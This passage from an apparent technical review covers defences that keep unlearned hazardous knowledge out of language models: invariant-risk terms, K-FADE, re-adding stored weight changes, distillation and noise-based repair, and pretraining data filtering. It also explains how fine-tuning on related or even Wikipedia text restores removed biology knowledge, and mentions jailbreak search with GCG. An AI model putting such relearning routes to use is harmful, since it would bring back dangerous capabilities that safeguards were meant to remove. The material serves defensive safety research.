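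Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to make the removal survive harmless customisation, meaning fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. They borrow from invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a model that is already a good solution in several settings at once, so that further training in any one of them should change it less. They add a term based on this idea to NPO or RMU, using a single unrelated fine-tuning dataset. They report that the method also protected against fine-tuning on tasks that were not part of the unlearning, with an average gain in robustness of 23 per cent over RMU across six such tasks. That figure does not measure the gain for NPO, and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks is an easier test than relearning on the forget set.

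### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider who keeps the weights can restore the unlearning after it wears off. McKinney and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with RMU, with ELM, and with their own method, K-FADE. K-FADE takes a few large steps that raise the loss on the forget set, and uses the curvature of the model's outputs on the retain set to choose steps that change those outputs as little as possible.

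They then fine-tuned all the weights for 200 steps of 8 examples each. Training on data related to biology restored nearly all of the biology knowledge, whichever removal method they had used. For RMU and ELM, ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE was the most resistant to Wikipedia text, but the knowledge returned after training on related documents, including harmless biology papers.

The repair is a single addition:

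new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

The bracketed term is the change from the first unlearning, which the provider has stored. Adding it again suppressed much of the knowledge that had returned, even in models trained directly on the forget set. K-FADE's update transferred better than RMU's or ELM's.

Nobody appears to have tried this with NPO, but a developer who trained NPO with low-rank adaptation would already have the update in a small separate file. The provider could instead run NPO again on the fine-tuned model, but that takes more compute. Either way, the provider should check that both the suppression and the customer's new skill have survived. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the repair.

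### Starting from new weights

The third model in Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment relearned slowly because it had never contained the unwanted ability. Their remedy is therefore to unlearn in the usual way, then train a new model with random starting weights to copy the unlearned model's token probabilities (distillation). The new model picks up the unlearned model's visible behaviour but much less of its hidden ability. This worked with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about forget-set text. It worked less well when unlearning had left a poor balance between forgetting and general ability. They did not test NPO.

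Training a whole new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β, unrelated to the β in NPO, sets the size of the noise. Distillation from the undamaged copy then restores the model's general ability. Higher values of α slowed relearning but meant the repair needed more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

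That result comes from small models, but it held over 500 steps of relearning at the learning rate that recovered the most of what had been removed. On WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning in every setting but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original training data.

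Filtering the pretraining data avoids the need for removal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained without text related to biological threats, substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. That is a far longer attack than any other described here. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, and it suits identifiable subjects such as virology better than habits such as rudeness, which can come from almost any part of the training data.

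### Hosted, customisable and open-weight models

If users can only send prompts, a hosted model's weights change only when its developer trains it further. Rerunning the unlearning after each update, or adding the stored change, is then the protection that takes the least effort, and resistance to relearning matters little. Users can still attack the model through prompts. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient against casual attempts to extract harmful content but not against a systematic search for jailbreaks. SAM's results against GCG may therefore justify its small overhead even for a hosted model.

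A fine-tuning service lets customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps control of the weights. BECON's terms suit this case because they worked best against small amounts of harmful data and modest training, and the provider sets the learning rate and the number of passes. The provider can also repair each customised model, run the harmful test prompts on it, and withhold it if it fails. A temporary defence is much more useful with this check than on its own.

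An attacker with open weights chooses the data, the optimiser and the length of training. Adding SAM or BECON to NPO would make an attack harder, but results on the harder tests give no reason to expect either to stop a determined attacker. For hazardous knowledge, filtering the pretraining data has the strongest evidence, and distillation is an option for a developer who already plans to produce a smaller model that way. Neither can stop someone from retraining the model to comply with harmful requests, but both can reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge a compliant model has. For insults and other behaviour that needs no special knowledge, a developer who releases the weights should assume that users can bring it back.
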